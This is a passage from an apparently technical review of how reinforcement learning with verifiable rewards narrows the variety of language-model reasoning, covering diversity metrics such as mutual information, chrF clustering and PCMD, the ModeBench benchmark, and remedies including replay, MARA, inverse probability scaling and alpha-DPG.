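Entropy can also stay high while a model's reasoning loses its connection to the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found this in agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. Some agents wrote varied reasoning that would have suited any problem equally well. The researchers call this template collapse, and they describe it with a standard identity from information theory:

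H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is everything the model has read before it starts reasoning, including the problem, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all problems. H(Z|X), which entropy monitoring tracks, is the variety among attempts at the same problem. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about which problem it belongs to.

Suppose there are two equally common problems. A healthy model writes trace A or B equally often for one and trace C or D equally often for the other. The total variety is 2 bits, of which 1 bit is variety within each problem and 1 bit is mutual information. A collapsed model writes A or B equally often for both problems. The variety within each problem is still 1 bit, so an entropy monitor shows no change, but the mutual information has fallen to zero.

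The identity also explains why a fall in entropy need not be harmful. A model that always writes the same trace for a given problem, and a different trace for every problem, has no variety within problems but high mutual information. Wang and colleagues call this compressed reasoning.

Researchers can't compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so they estimate it from the rollouts. The model calculates how probable each reasoning trace would be after each problem in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the problem, a trace should be most probable after the problem that produced it. With 64 problems, a fully collapsed model would pass this test only 1.56% of the time, by chance. Another version of the estimate compares the trace's log-probability after its own problem with the log of its average probability across all the problems in the batch.

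One such estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information therefore tracked performance more closely than entropy did, though only moderately. The test can also miss reasoning that hardly varies between problems, because a trace that copied a problem's numbers into a fixed template would still be easy to match to that problem.

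Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to an imbalance in the updates. When attempts at a problem earn similar rewards, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus outweigh the reward, and both act on every trace regardless of the problem. When the researchers sorted problems by the variance of their rewards, the part of the update due to the reward grew with the variance, while the part due to the other two terms stayed about the same. Training only on the problems with the most varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the problem and improved performance.

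### Overlap of word sequences

Some measures compare the texts directly, without using the model's own probabilities. A common one, Distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. "Add 3 then add 3" contains four pairs of adjacent words, three of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.75. Self-BLEU scores how much each output overlaps with the others and averages the scores, so a high value means low variety.

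*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) points out that such measures can miss a narrowing of ideas when different words express the same idea. In mathematics, renaming the unknown from x to n makes two otherwise identical derivations look different.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, used overlap to count groups of similar traces. Their measure, chrF, works on short sequences of characters, so that "add" and "adding" partly match:

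chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P is the share of one trace's character sequences that also occur in the other trace, R is the same share with the traces swapped, and β sets their relative weight. The researchers drew 256 traces per problem from each model, computed chrF in both directions for every pair, and averaged the two scores. They then grouped traces at a similarity threshold of 60 out of 100, treating correct and incorrect traces separately.

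The table shows the average number of groups per problem for four related models with 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell gives the average for correct traces, then for incorrect ones.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
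| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning compresses incorrect traces and supervised fine-tuning expands correct ones. Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of groups of correct traces in five of the six comparisons. This is good evidence that it makes the text more uniform, because it usually produces more correct traces, which would otherwise fall into more groups.

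The other changes are harder to interpret, because the number of groups depends on the number of traces. A model that makes fewer mistakes will have fewer groups of incorrect traces even if its mistakes are as varied as before. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may come from having more correct traces to group. The researchers take the increase as a sign of new solution strategies, but a measure based on overlapping characters can't distinguish a new strategy from a new style of writing.

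### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two lists u and v is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The average distance between all pairs of texts is a simple measure of variety. The Vendi Score converts the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different texts. It is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of texts. Ten identical texts score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

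Ba and colleagues argue that such totals don't distinguish well between clusters of near-duplicates and broad coverage. Their own score, in its simplest form, joins all the texts into a tree with the smallest possible total length and adds up the squares of the links:

PLDiv = ¼ × (sum of squared link lengths)

If the links have lengths 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.165, and the longest link accounts for 97% of it. An exact copy of a text adds nothing to the score, and a light rewording adds very little.

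All these scores depend on which texts the embedding model places close together. Changing one sign can make a derivation invalid but may barely change its embedding, while rewriting a sentence as an equation may change the embedding a lot. Ba and colleagues checked their score partly by comparing it with human ratings of short texts such as story endings. Agreement with those ratings is weak evidence that the score can distinguish two methods of proof.

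Matsutani and colleagues computed embeddings for single steps instead of whole traces, treating each sentence as a step. They used the embeddings to sort the sentences from all four models into 2,000 clusters, and made each cluster a point in a graph. Whenever a trace moved from one cluster to another, they drew an arrow between the two points. Each trace thus became a path through the graph, and 256 traces on one problem showed which kinds of step a model relied on.

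They then ranked the points by how often the traces visited them. The frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made the fall about 2.5 times as steep, and supervised fine-tuning made it about a third as steep. If the frequency halves every 50 ranks in the base model, for example, it halves every 20 ranks after reinforcement learning and every 150 after fine-tuning. The same pattern held for the number of connections each point had and for how often it lay on the shortest route between two others.

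Training also changed the overall shape of the graphs. The base model's graph consisted of communities with few links between them. Reinforcement learning produced a graph dominated by a few hubs, and fine-tuning produced one that was well connected throughout. Both kinds of training made small loops more common, which the researchers associate with going back and checking earlier work.

The compared models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the contrast doesn't isolate the training method. The fine-tuned models also learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model whose habits may account for much of the expansion. An extra experiment with a different set of teacher traces gave consistent results. Even so, a hub in the graph represents a common kind of sentence, and two different methods can share many sentences of the same kind, so they may look similar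 in the graph.

### A model as judge

A language model can read two solutions and decide whether they use the same method. After the judge has sorted the solutions into groups, a researcher can count the groups or calculate their entropy:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log p)

Here p is the share of solutions in each group. Unlike token entropy, this figure ignores differences in wording, provided that the judge does.

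d'Aliberti and colleagues object that a judge adds a cost for every output and that the measured variety then depends on the judge. Its mistakes can create variety where there is none. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, so if all sixteen use the same method and the judge wrongly separates 5% of the pairs, it reports six differences. A constant error rate would matter less in a comparison before and after training, but training also changes how a model writes, and the error rate may change with it. The judge also needs a definition of "method". A solution with vectors and one with coordinates may count as one method or two.

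### A program that identifies the solution mode

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by choosing tasks in which a program can both check an answer and identify its solution mode. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five domains and five levels of difficulty, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per domain at each level used for training. The last column gives the average number of known modes per problem at the easiest level.

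| Domain | Task | Two correct answers share a mode if they | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour the points so that no linked points match | give every point the same colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | do the same calculation | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | return the same four divisors | 229.4 |
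| MathIR | Solve a linear equation by choosing steps from a menu | pass through the same equations | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | use the same ingredients | 18.2 |

In one Countdown problem, the goal is to write an expression that equals 18 using 3, 6 and 9 once each. The program evaluates the expression, then converts it into a tree that records which operation applies to which numbers. It ignores the order of the numbers in a sum or product, so (6 × 9) / 3 and (9 × 6) / 3 count as the same mode. Dividing first, as in 6 × (9 / 3), is a different mode, and 3 + 6 + 9 is a third.

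Of ModeBench's five domains, only Countdown and MathIR distinguish routes to the same result. In the other three, the modes are different results, which a model might reach by the same reasoning. The prompts also ask for an answer without an explanation. ModeBench therefore measures the variety of answers that a program can execute, and d'Aliberti and colleagues say that it doesn't measure the variety of unrestricted reasoning traces.

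### Separating variety from accuracy

The obvious score is the number of distinct correct modes in K attempts. If a model is correct with probability P, and a share q of its correct answers belongs to a given mode, each attempt produces that mode with probability P × q. The expected count is:

distinct@K = sum over modes of [1 − (1 − P × q)^K]

This count rises with accuracy as well as variety. In the example below, the less varied model has the higher count because it is right more often.

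| Model | Correct answers | Split between two modes | distinct@8 | 1 − sum of q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50/50 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% | 90/10 | 1.57 | 0.18 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use the measure in the last column, which they call pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

PCMD = 1 − (sum over modes of q²)

PCMD is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to different modes. It equals 0 if every correct answer uses the same mode and 1 − 1/m if the answers divide evenly among m modes. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species. The effective number of modes is 1 / (1 − PCMD), which is 2.0 for model A and 1.2 for model B.

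PCMD is undefined when a model gives fewer than two correct answers to a problem, so an average across problems leaves out the ones the model finds hardest. Rare modes also barely affect PCMD, though they may matter a great deal over hundreds of attempts. If a model uses one mode 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among ten others, its PCMD is 0.189, compared with 0.18 if it uses only one other mode.

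### Less variety after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained small models on each domain for eight passes, with 16 rollouts per problem. For a model with 3 billion parameters, they used GRPO and two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. With three methods and five domains, there were 15 comparisons, and PCMD fell in 14 of them. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

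Training changes which problems a model solves at least twice, and this could distort the averages. In a further test on graph colouring and PantryPlan, the researchers drew 64 new answers per problem and counted only problems that a model had solved at least twice both before and after Dr. GRPO. PCMD fell for all three model sizes in both domains, and in each of the 30 training runs.

The most extreme case was a model with half a billion parameters on the Python task. At the start, the texts of its eight answers to a problem almost always all differed, but by the end all eight were identical in every run. Only 1.5% of the rollout groups in this task contained both correct and incorrect answers, so the model could learn very little from the reward. These are small models writing short answers in narrow domains, and the loss of variety may differ in size for large models that reason at length.

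### Frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open frontier models without training them. On the hardest of the three levels they used for graph colouring, GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 problems, and all 1,024 were correct. On average, the eight answers contained only 1.16 distinct colourings. About 95% of the pairs were identical, compared with the 19% or so that even use of the valid colourings would give. Further sampling helped little. On 32 such problems, 512 attempts produced an average of 1.72 colourings.

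High accuracy doesn't guarantee varied reasoning. Across the first three levels, the frontier models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% correctly.

This result can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the researchers didn't compare each frontier model with its own base model. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or greater size could also have concentrated the answers. A systematic method could have had the same effect, since a solver that always tries colour 1 first will keep arriving at the same colouring. Each prompt requires only one valid answer, so giving the same one each time isn't an error.

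Other tests show that variety depends on the prompt, the use of explicit reasoning and the model. On MathIR, removing guidance from the prompt raised the number of modes in eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by about 0.87. Switching off explicit reasoning raised PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3, but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also gave different answers from one another. For every pair of models, four answers from each together contained more modes than eight answers from one of them did on average.

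### Keeping every mode in practice

During ordinary RLVR, a rare mode may stop appearing in the rollouts. The remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose is to store one example of each mode when the model first finds it, up to 16 per problem. At every later step, the model trains on its new rollouts as usual and also on the stored examples for one problem. The replay loss is:

replay loss = −(average over stored modes of log-probability of the example / its length in tokens)

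Lowering this loss makes the stored examples more probable. It works like a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes, except that a mode found once gets as much training as one found a thousand times. The method is called Re:Max when added to MaxRL and Re:Dr when added to Dr. GRPO. The table shows the effect of adding replay, averaged over the domains. Each cell gives the change in pass@8 in percentage points, then the change in PCMD.

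| Model | Re:Dr compared with Dr. GRPO | Re:Max compared with MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 / +0.294 | +30.7 / +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 / +0.271 | +13.3 / +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 / +0.134 | +15.4 / +0.088 |

The versions with and without replay used the same number of rollouts, but replay required extra computation for the stored examples. To test whether weighting the modes equally mattered, the researchers also tried replaying them in proportion to how often they appeared. On the smallest model, equal weighting produced about 0.32 more additional modes per problem than proportional replay, with no detectable difference in pass@8. Equal weighting therefore explains part of the gain in variety. The gain in accuracy seems to come from replay itself, which gives the model something to learn from even when all its new rollouts earn the same reward.

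A strong KL penalty can also preserve variety, but only the variety that the starting model already has. On PantryPlan, where the smallest model began with a PCMD of about 0.91, the penalty did better than Re:Dr on both variety and pass@8. On MathIR, the same penalty left pass@8 at 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for Re:Dr.

Some of the measured gains depend on how finely the program divides the modes. In the Python task, returning 3 as a divisor of 18 and returning 6 count as different modes, although both come from the factorisation 3 × 6. Merging such pairs reduced Re:Dr's advantage in distinct modes from 0.43 to 0.08 on the second level and eliminated it on the third.

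They also tested whether the extra modes were useful. They took four correct answers to a problem, removed an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Re:Dr raised the chance that at least one answer still worked by 19.7 percentage points in graph colouring and 9.8 in PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 in MathIR.

Replay also helped on ordinary maths benchmarks, but for a different reason. On AMC23, pass@32 was 87.5% for the base model, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% after Re:Dr. These benchmarks check only the final answer, so every correct derivation counts as the same mode and the model stores just one example per problem. Replay can stop the model from losing a solution, but it can't balance different methods. MaxRL reached 85.0% on AMC23 without replay, and adding replay made no difference. To preserve different derivations, Re:Max would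 need a checker that can tell them apart, and none exists for most maths problems.

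## Whether the training objective itself causes the narrowing

Training adjusts a model to raise a score called the objective, which is the average reward minus any KL penalty. Narrowing could have two causes. The highest-scoring model might be narrow, in which case even perfect training would produce a narrow model. Or the highest-scoring model might be varied, but training might fail to reach it because each update is small and uses only a few rollouts.

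### The best possible model under a KL penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what ordinary reinforcement learning would produce if it worked perfectly. The objective for one problem is:

score = average of R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer, R(y) is its reward, π is the trained model's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. The KL term is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the trained model's own answers, so both parts fit under a single average:

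score = −β × average of [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

G(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The score then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ G). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the score is highest when π equals G.

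Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by exp(10), or about 22,026.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight before dividing by Z | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 6,608 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 2,203 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.00007 |

The reference model and the optimum both give A three times the probability of B. Lowering β reduces C's probability further but doesn't change this ratio. Total entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.81, but only because C, the wrong answer, has lost almost all its probability.

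Both correct answers also become 2.5 times as likely, so a model at this optimum would have a higher pass@k than the reference model at every k. When rewards are equal, then, the objective can't explain why a model loses coverage of the problems it trains on. (It says nothing directly about other problems, which training affects through the shared parameters.)

In *Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues call a model varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If the reference model makes one correct answer, A, 1,000 times as likely as another, B, the optimum keeps that ratio whatever the value of β. By this standard the model has collapsed, although it is no narrower among correct answers than it was before training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer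 keeps a probability above zero. That is true but a weak guarantee, since answer C in the example would appear about once in 15,000 attempts.

### When correct answers earn slightly different rewards

For any two answers, Z cancels out of the comparison:

G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

A fixed difference in reward therefore multiplies the ratio by an amount that grows exponentially as β falls. Suppose B loses 0.1 points because the model tends to format that answer badly:

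| β | Effect of a 0.1 difference in reward | Ratio of A to B at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.04 | × 12 | 37 to 1 |
| 0.001 | × 2.7 × 10⁴³ | about 8 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

*DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and DeepSeek-AI later used 0.001, so these are realistic settings. With the lowest value, training that fully optimized the objective would eliminate a correct answer because of its formatting. In this case the objective itself causes the narrowing. This happens only when correct answers receive different rewards, for example because the developers add points for format. A reward of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one avoids the problem.

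Even when A and B earn equal rewards, the objective barely penalizes a model for dropping B. In the first example, a model that always answered A would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.30), or 1.20, compared with log 2.5, or 0.92, at the optimum. At β = 0.001, that difference is equivalent to only 0.0003 points of reward. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of A and B earns the maximum score, so the mixture the model ends up with depends entirely on the training process.

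### Why the favourite pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that path. They assumed exact averages instead of samples, infinitely small steps, and a separate adjustable score for each answer. Under these conditions, the ratio of two answers changes as follows:

rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

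Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. In the example, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.60, but A's update starts at 0.18 and B's at 0.06 because A is more common. The same effect helps one solution displace another, and A's lead keeps growing. Sinha and colleagues conclude that one answer must eventually take all the probability, even with perfect exploration. Two answers with equal updates would stay level, but the smallest disturbance would put one ahead.

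Solving their equations for this example shows how the ratio changes as the model becomes more accurate:

| Share of correct answers | Ratio of A to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 0.013 |

When accuracy reaches 90%, B is no more likely than it was at the start, and its probability falls after that. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the model moves through the rows of this table, but not the ratios in it.

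The example also shows that the collapse can be slow. Sinha and colleagues say the ratio grows exponentially, but that requires a lasting gap between the two updates. When correct answers earn equal rewards, both advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answer disappears. Each further tenfold cut in errors takes roughly ten times as long as the one before, so a training run of ordinary length may end well before the collapse is complete.

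Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds whatever the regularisation, as long as the model maximises expected reward. But a KL penalty changes what the model maximises, and exact updates on the penalised objective would eventually restore the ratio of 3 to 1. This may take a long time, because the penalty's effect on an answer is also proportional to the answer's current probability, so it is weak once B is rare.

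### What a group of eight rollouts misses

In practice, training samples only a few rollouts per problem. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) model the effect of this in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They assume that training draws one set of answers from the base model, gives the correct ones a reward of 1, and gives every other answer 0, including correct answers that were not drawn. They prove that the more probable a correct answer is under the base model, the more likely training is to raise its probability, and they call this selection bias.

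In the example, eight attempts include A but not B about 41% of the time, and B but not A about 4% of the time. If B is missing, the formula for the optimum gives A a probability of 0.9999 and B only 0.000015. (Actual training draws new rollouts at each step and moves only a little each time, so a single miss does much less damage.)

In Gai and colleagues' model, selection bias causes the narrowing. They also name reinforcement bias as a cause, meaning that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it started with. In the example, A gains 0.45 and B gains 0.15, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. Gai and colleagues' own measure of diversity among correct answers doesn't change either.

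Selection puts rare solution modes at a much greater disadvantage. With eight rollouts per group, a mode with a probability of 0.01 appears in only about 8% of groups (1 − 0.99⁸). In the other 92%, it tends to lose probability to the modes that did appear, as in the simplified model behind BroRL. A group that includes the mode can reverse the loss, but such groups become less common as the mode gets rarer. At a probability of 0.001, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

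In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated training with 300 possible responses, some of which formed two equally rewarded modes. When the two modes started with equal probability and the updates used exact averages, they stayed equal. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, one mode pulled ahead, and smaller groups generally made the imbalance worse. They also ran 900 trials with a KL penalty in which some modes started larger than others. In 92.4% of these, a mode fell below one expected appearance per group within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6% of those modes rose back above that level in the next 200 updates.

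An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in a language model. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. Across several values of β, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred, and the rest settled on 2. With equal rewards, the objective's optimum keeps both answers in the base model's original ratio, so it can't explain the collapse to one answer or the switch to 2. This points to the training procedure instead.

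### Paying more for rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the optimum itself treats correct answers equally. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the correct answer in the batch that the reference model finds most probable, z, and gives every correct answer y the reward:

new reward = R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

In the example with β = 0.1, A keeps its reward of 1 and B gets 1 + 0.1 × log 3, or about 1.11. This bonus moves the optimal probabilities of A and B from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.50 each. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the model learned to give both answers about equally often in many MARA runs, and MARA matched ordinary training in correctness.

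They also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer creative requests, using rewards assigned by a second model. The table compares two versions of MARA with GRPO and a closely related method, RLOO. The test reward comes from a different reward model from the one used in training.

| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
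| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA reached a slightly lower training reward than RLOO but scored higher on the test. The evidence on variety is mixed. Only the forward version gives clearly more distinct answers than GRPO, given standard errors of about 0.25 in the counts, and neither version beats GRPO when variety is measured with embeddings.

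Gai and colleagues propose a closely related remedy, differential smoothing, which subtracts γ × log π_ref(y) from the reward of correct answers only, where γ sets the strength. In the example, the ratio of A to B at the optimum becomes 3^(1 − γ/β). If γ equals β, the ratio is 1 to 1, the same as with MARA. Gai and colleagues restrict this bonus for unlikely answers to correct ones because it would otherwise also reward unusual mistakes. They found that giving the bonus to all unlikely answers improved results on Countdown, where problems have many solutions, but worsened them on MATH500. Differential smoothing improved both pass@1 and pass@k over ordinary GRPO, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024.

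Both methods balance probability across complete traces rather than across solution methods. If the model can word an algebraic solution in a million ways and a geometric one in a thousand, giving every correct trace the same probability would favour algebra by 1,000 to 1. An unusual phrase or an unnecessary step also makes a trace less probable and so raises its reward. The test with 1 and 2 avoids this problem because its answers are very short.

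Sinha and colleagues work with final outcomes instead. Their method, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group, which cancels the p in their equation. In theory, the model then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. Suppose A and B are both correct, and seven of eight rollouts give A and one gives B. Ordinary GRPO makes no update, because every rollout gets the same reward. With IPS, each A gets a reward of 1/0.875, or about 1.14, and the single B gets 1/0.125, or 8, so the update favours B.

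IPS was tested on the HypoSpace benchmark. Each problem in this benchmark has many valid answers, and a program can list them all. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each trained model produced.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Find cause-and-effect diagrams that fit the data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Reconstruct 3D structures from a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Find logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5 | 60.7 |

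These are by far the largest gains in variety from any of the remedies, but IPS is sensitive to its settings. On the first task, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and upper limit on the scaling, and the results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The table shows the best result. Larger groups did not reliably help, because a very rare outcome in a large group gets an enormous reward, which makes training unstable.

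A further test used models that design drug molecules. On one of its two tasks, the standard method, REINVENT, found 1 good molecule and IPS found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found 5,433 on a task with the same name and quality threshold. The two teams' settings evidently differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to IPS.

IPS also can't reward an outcome that is missing from the group, and it doesn't distinguish between routes to the same outcome. Sinha and colleagues observed that their model still settled on a few routes to each outcome. On ordinary maths problems, IPS therefore can't keep derivations of the same answer varied, and neither can Re:Max.

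### Changing the divergence

Other researchers attribute the narrowing to the kind of KL divergence rather than to the rewards. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so an answer that the model has stopped giving contributes almost nothing. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so that answer still adds to the penalty. If B's probability falls from 0.10 to one in a million, its term in the forward KL is 0.10 × log(0.10/0.000001), or 1.15, and the term grows without limit as B gets rarer.

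Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a method called DPH-RL on this idea in *The Choice of Divergence*. Before training, the model attempts every problem. It trains on the problems it finds difficult with ordinary rewards and no penalty. On those it already solves almost every time, it trains to keep its original correct answers probable, using either forward KL or a related divergence. They report that DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in experiments on maths and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

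Li and colleagues also found that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. They report that DPH-RL prevented this kind of forgetting on tasks outside the training domain. But in practice, the forward-KL version amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's stored answers to only some of the problems, so the benefit could come from rehearsing those answers alone, whatever the choice of divergence.

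DPH-RL did less well in an outside test by Li, Galhotra and Cardie, who trained a model with half a billion parameters and averaged its results over six maths benchmarks. DPH-RL scored 24.0% with one attempt and 45.1% with eight, slightly below GRPO's 24.8% and 45.4%. Li, Galhotra and Cardie's own method, which replays a stored solution only when it has become less likely than it was under the base model, scored 24.9% and 46.9%. Their model was far smaller than those in the original DPH-RL experiments, and eight attempts may be too few for a difference in coverage to appear.

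### Matching a filtered distribution

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) propose in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that a trained model should have the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. In the example, this gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. The optimum under a KL penalty approaches the same distribution as β gets smaller. The researchers regard this target as ideal because it preserves every correct solution in the base model, and they attribute the loss of diversity to using reverse KL to approach it.

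GX-Chen and colleagues disagree on both points. They consider it a defect that the target leaves rare solutions rare. They also argue that reverse KL got its reputation for settling on one peak from cases where the model is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence. They show that a forward KL penalty, like the usual reverse KL penalty, leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

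The method of Kruszewski and colleagues, α-DPG, has a setting that moves between the two divergences. Each answer gets the reward:

reward = (target probability / current probability)^(1 − α) − 1

They cap this at 10, because training is otherwise unstable at low α. Suppose the model has drifted to the probabilities in the third column:

| Answer | Target | Current model | Reward at α = 0.25 | Reward at α = 0.999 |
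|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | +2.34 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | −1 | −1 |

With α near 1, which is close to reverse KL, all correct answers receive nearly the same reward, as in ordinary RLVR. Lowering α gives the model a much larger reward for correct answers it rarely produces.

In one set of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a faulty proof can't pass by luck. It was then tested on 200 new theorems. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty scored well above the untrained model at pass@1 but below it at pass@16. For one theorem, it wrote the same proof 16 times. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods and still improved accuracy considerably over the untrained model. Training with α at 0.995 or above matched the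 accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and usually kept more coverage.

Models with higher coverage had lower single-attempt accuracy. GRPO and α-DPG at α = 0.999 both made many moderately hard theorems easy, but after training the model failed in 256 attempts to prove other theorems it had sometimes proved before. At α = 0.25, it lost the ability to prove only three theorems, but fewer became easy.

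GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) gave a similarly cautious result, although α = 0.25 reached higher coverage. That penalty uses reverse KL, the divergence that Kruszewski and colleagues blame for the narrowing, so a large part of the loss of coverage under plain GRPO may come from having no penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether α changes where training ends up or only how it gets there. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training, but leave it to future work.

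### What a successful remedy proves

These remedies show that a model can learn from automatically checked answers without losing as much variety as it does under GRPO. They are weaker evidence about why GRPO reduces variety. MARA changes the optimum, but it also gives a rare answer a larger reward whenever one appears, which would help even if small groups were the only problem. IPS follows from the analysis of winner-takes-all dynamics, but it also lets the model learn from groups in which every rollout is correct. Re:Max and Bayesian Boundary Gating are based on still other explanations, and they also preserve variety or coverage. The success of these methods can't confirm all the explanations that inspired them.

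A more direct test would keep the objective fixed and vary only the number of rollouts per group. If small samples cause the narrowing, it should fade as the groups grow, but larger groups should not stop it if the initially more probable mode gains probability even under exact updates. The simulation by Li, Galhotra and Cardie supports sampling as the cause when two modes start equally probable. That is the one case where the equation of Sinha and colleagues also predicts no drift under exact updates. The two accounts differ when one mode starts out more probable, as it nearly always will in a language model.

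Remedies also don't transfer reliably between tasks. One older remedy gives a bonus to correct answers that the model ranks as unlikely. In the Lean experiments, it raised accuracy with little effect on coverage. In tests by Li, Galhotra and Cardie on ordinary maths, training with the bonus lowered the smaller model's average accuracy from 20.9% to 16.4%. A Lean proof counts only if every step is valid, whereas a maths benchmark can also reward an unlikely trace that reached the right number by luck.

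None of these studies used a model near the size of today's leading systems. The largest, used by Li and colleagues, had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Some of the training runs were also short. Kruszewski and colleagues generated about 100,000 rollouts per run, compared with more than five million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If rare solutions disappear gradually, a remedy that preserves them over 200 steps may only delay their loss in a run of 10,000 steps.

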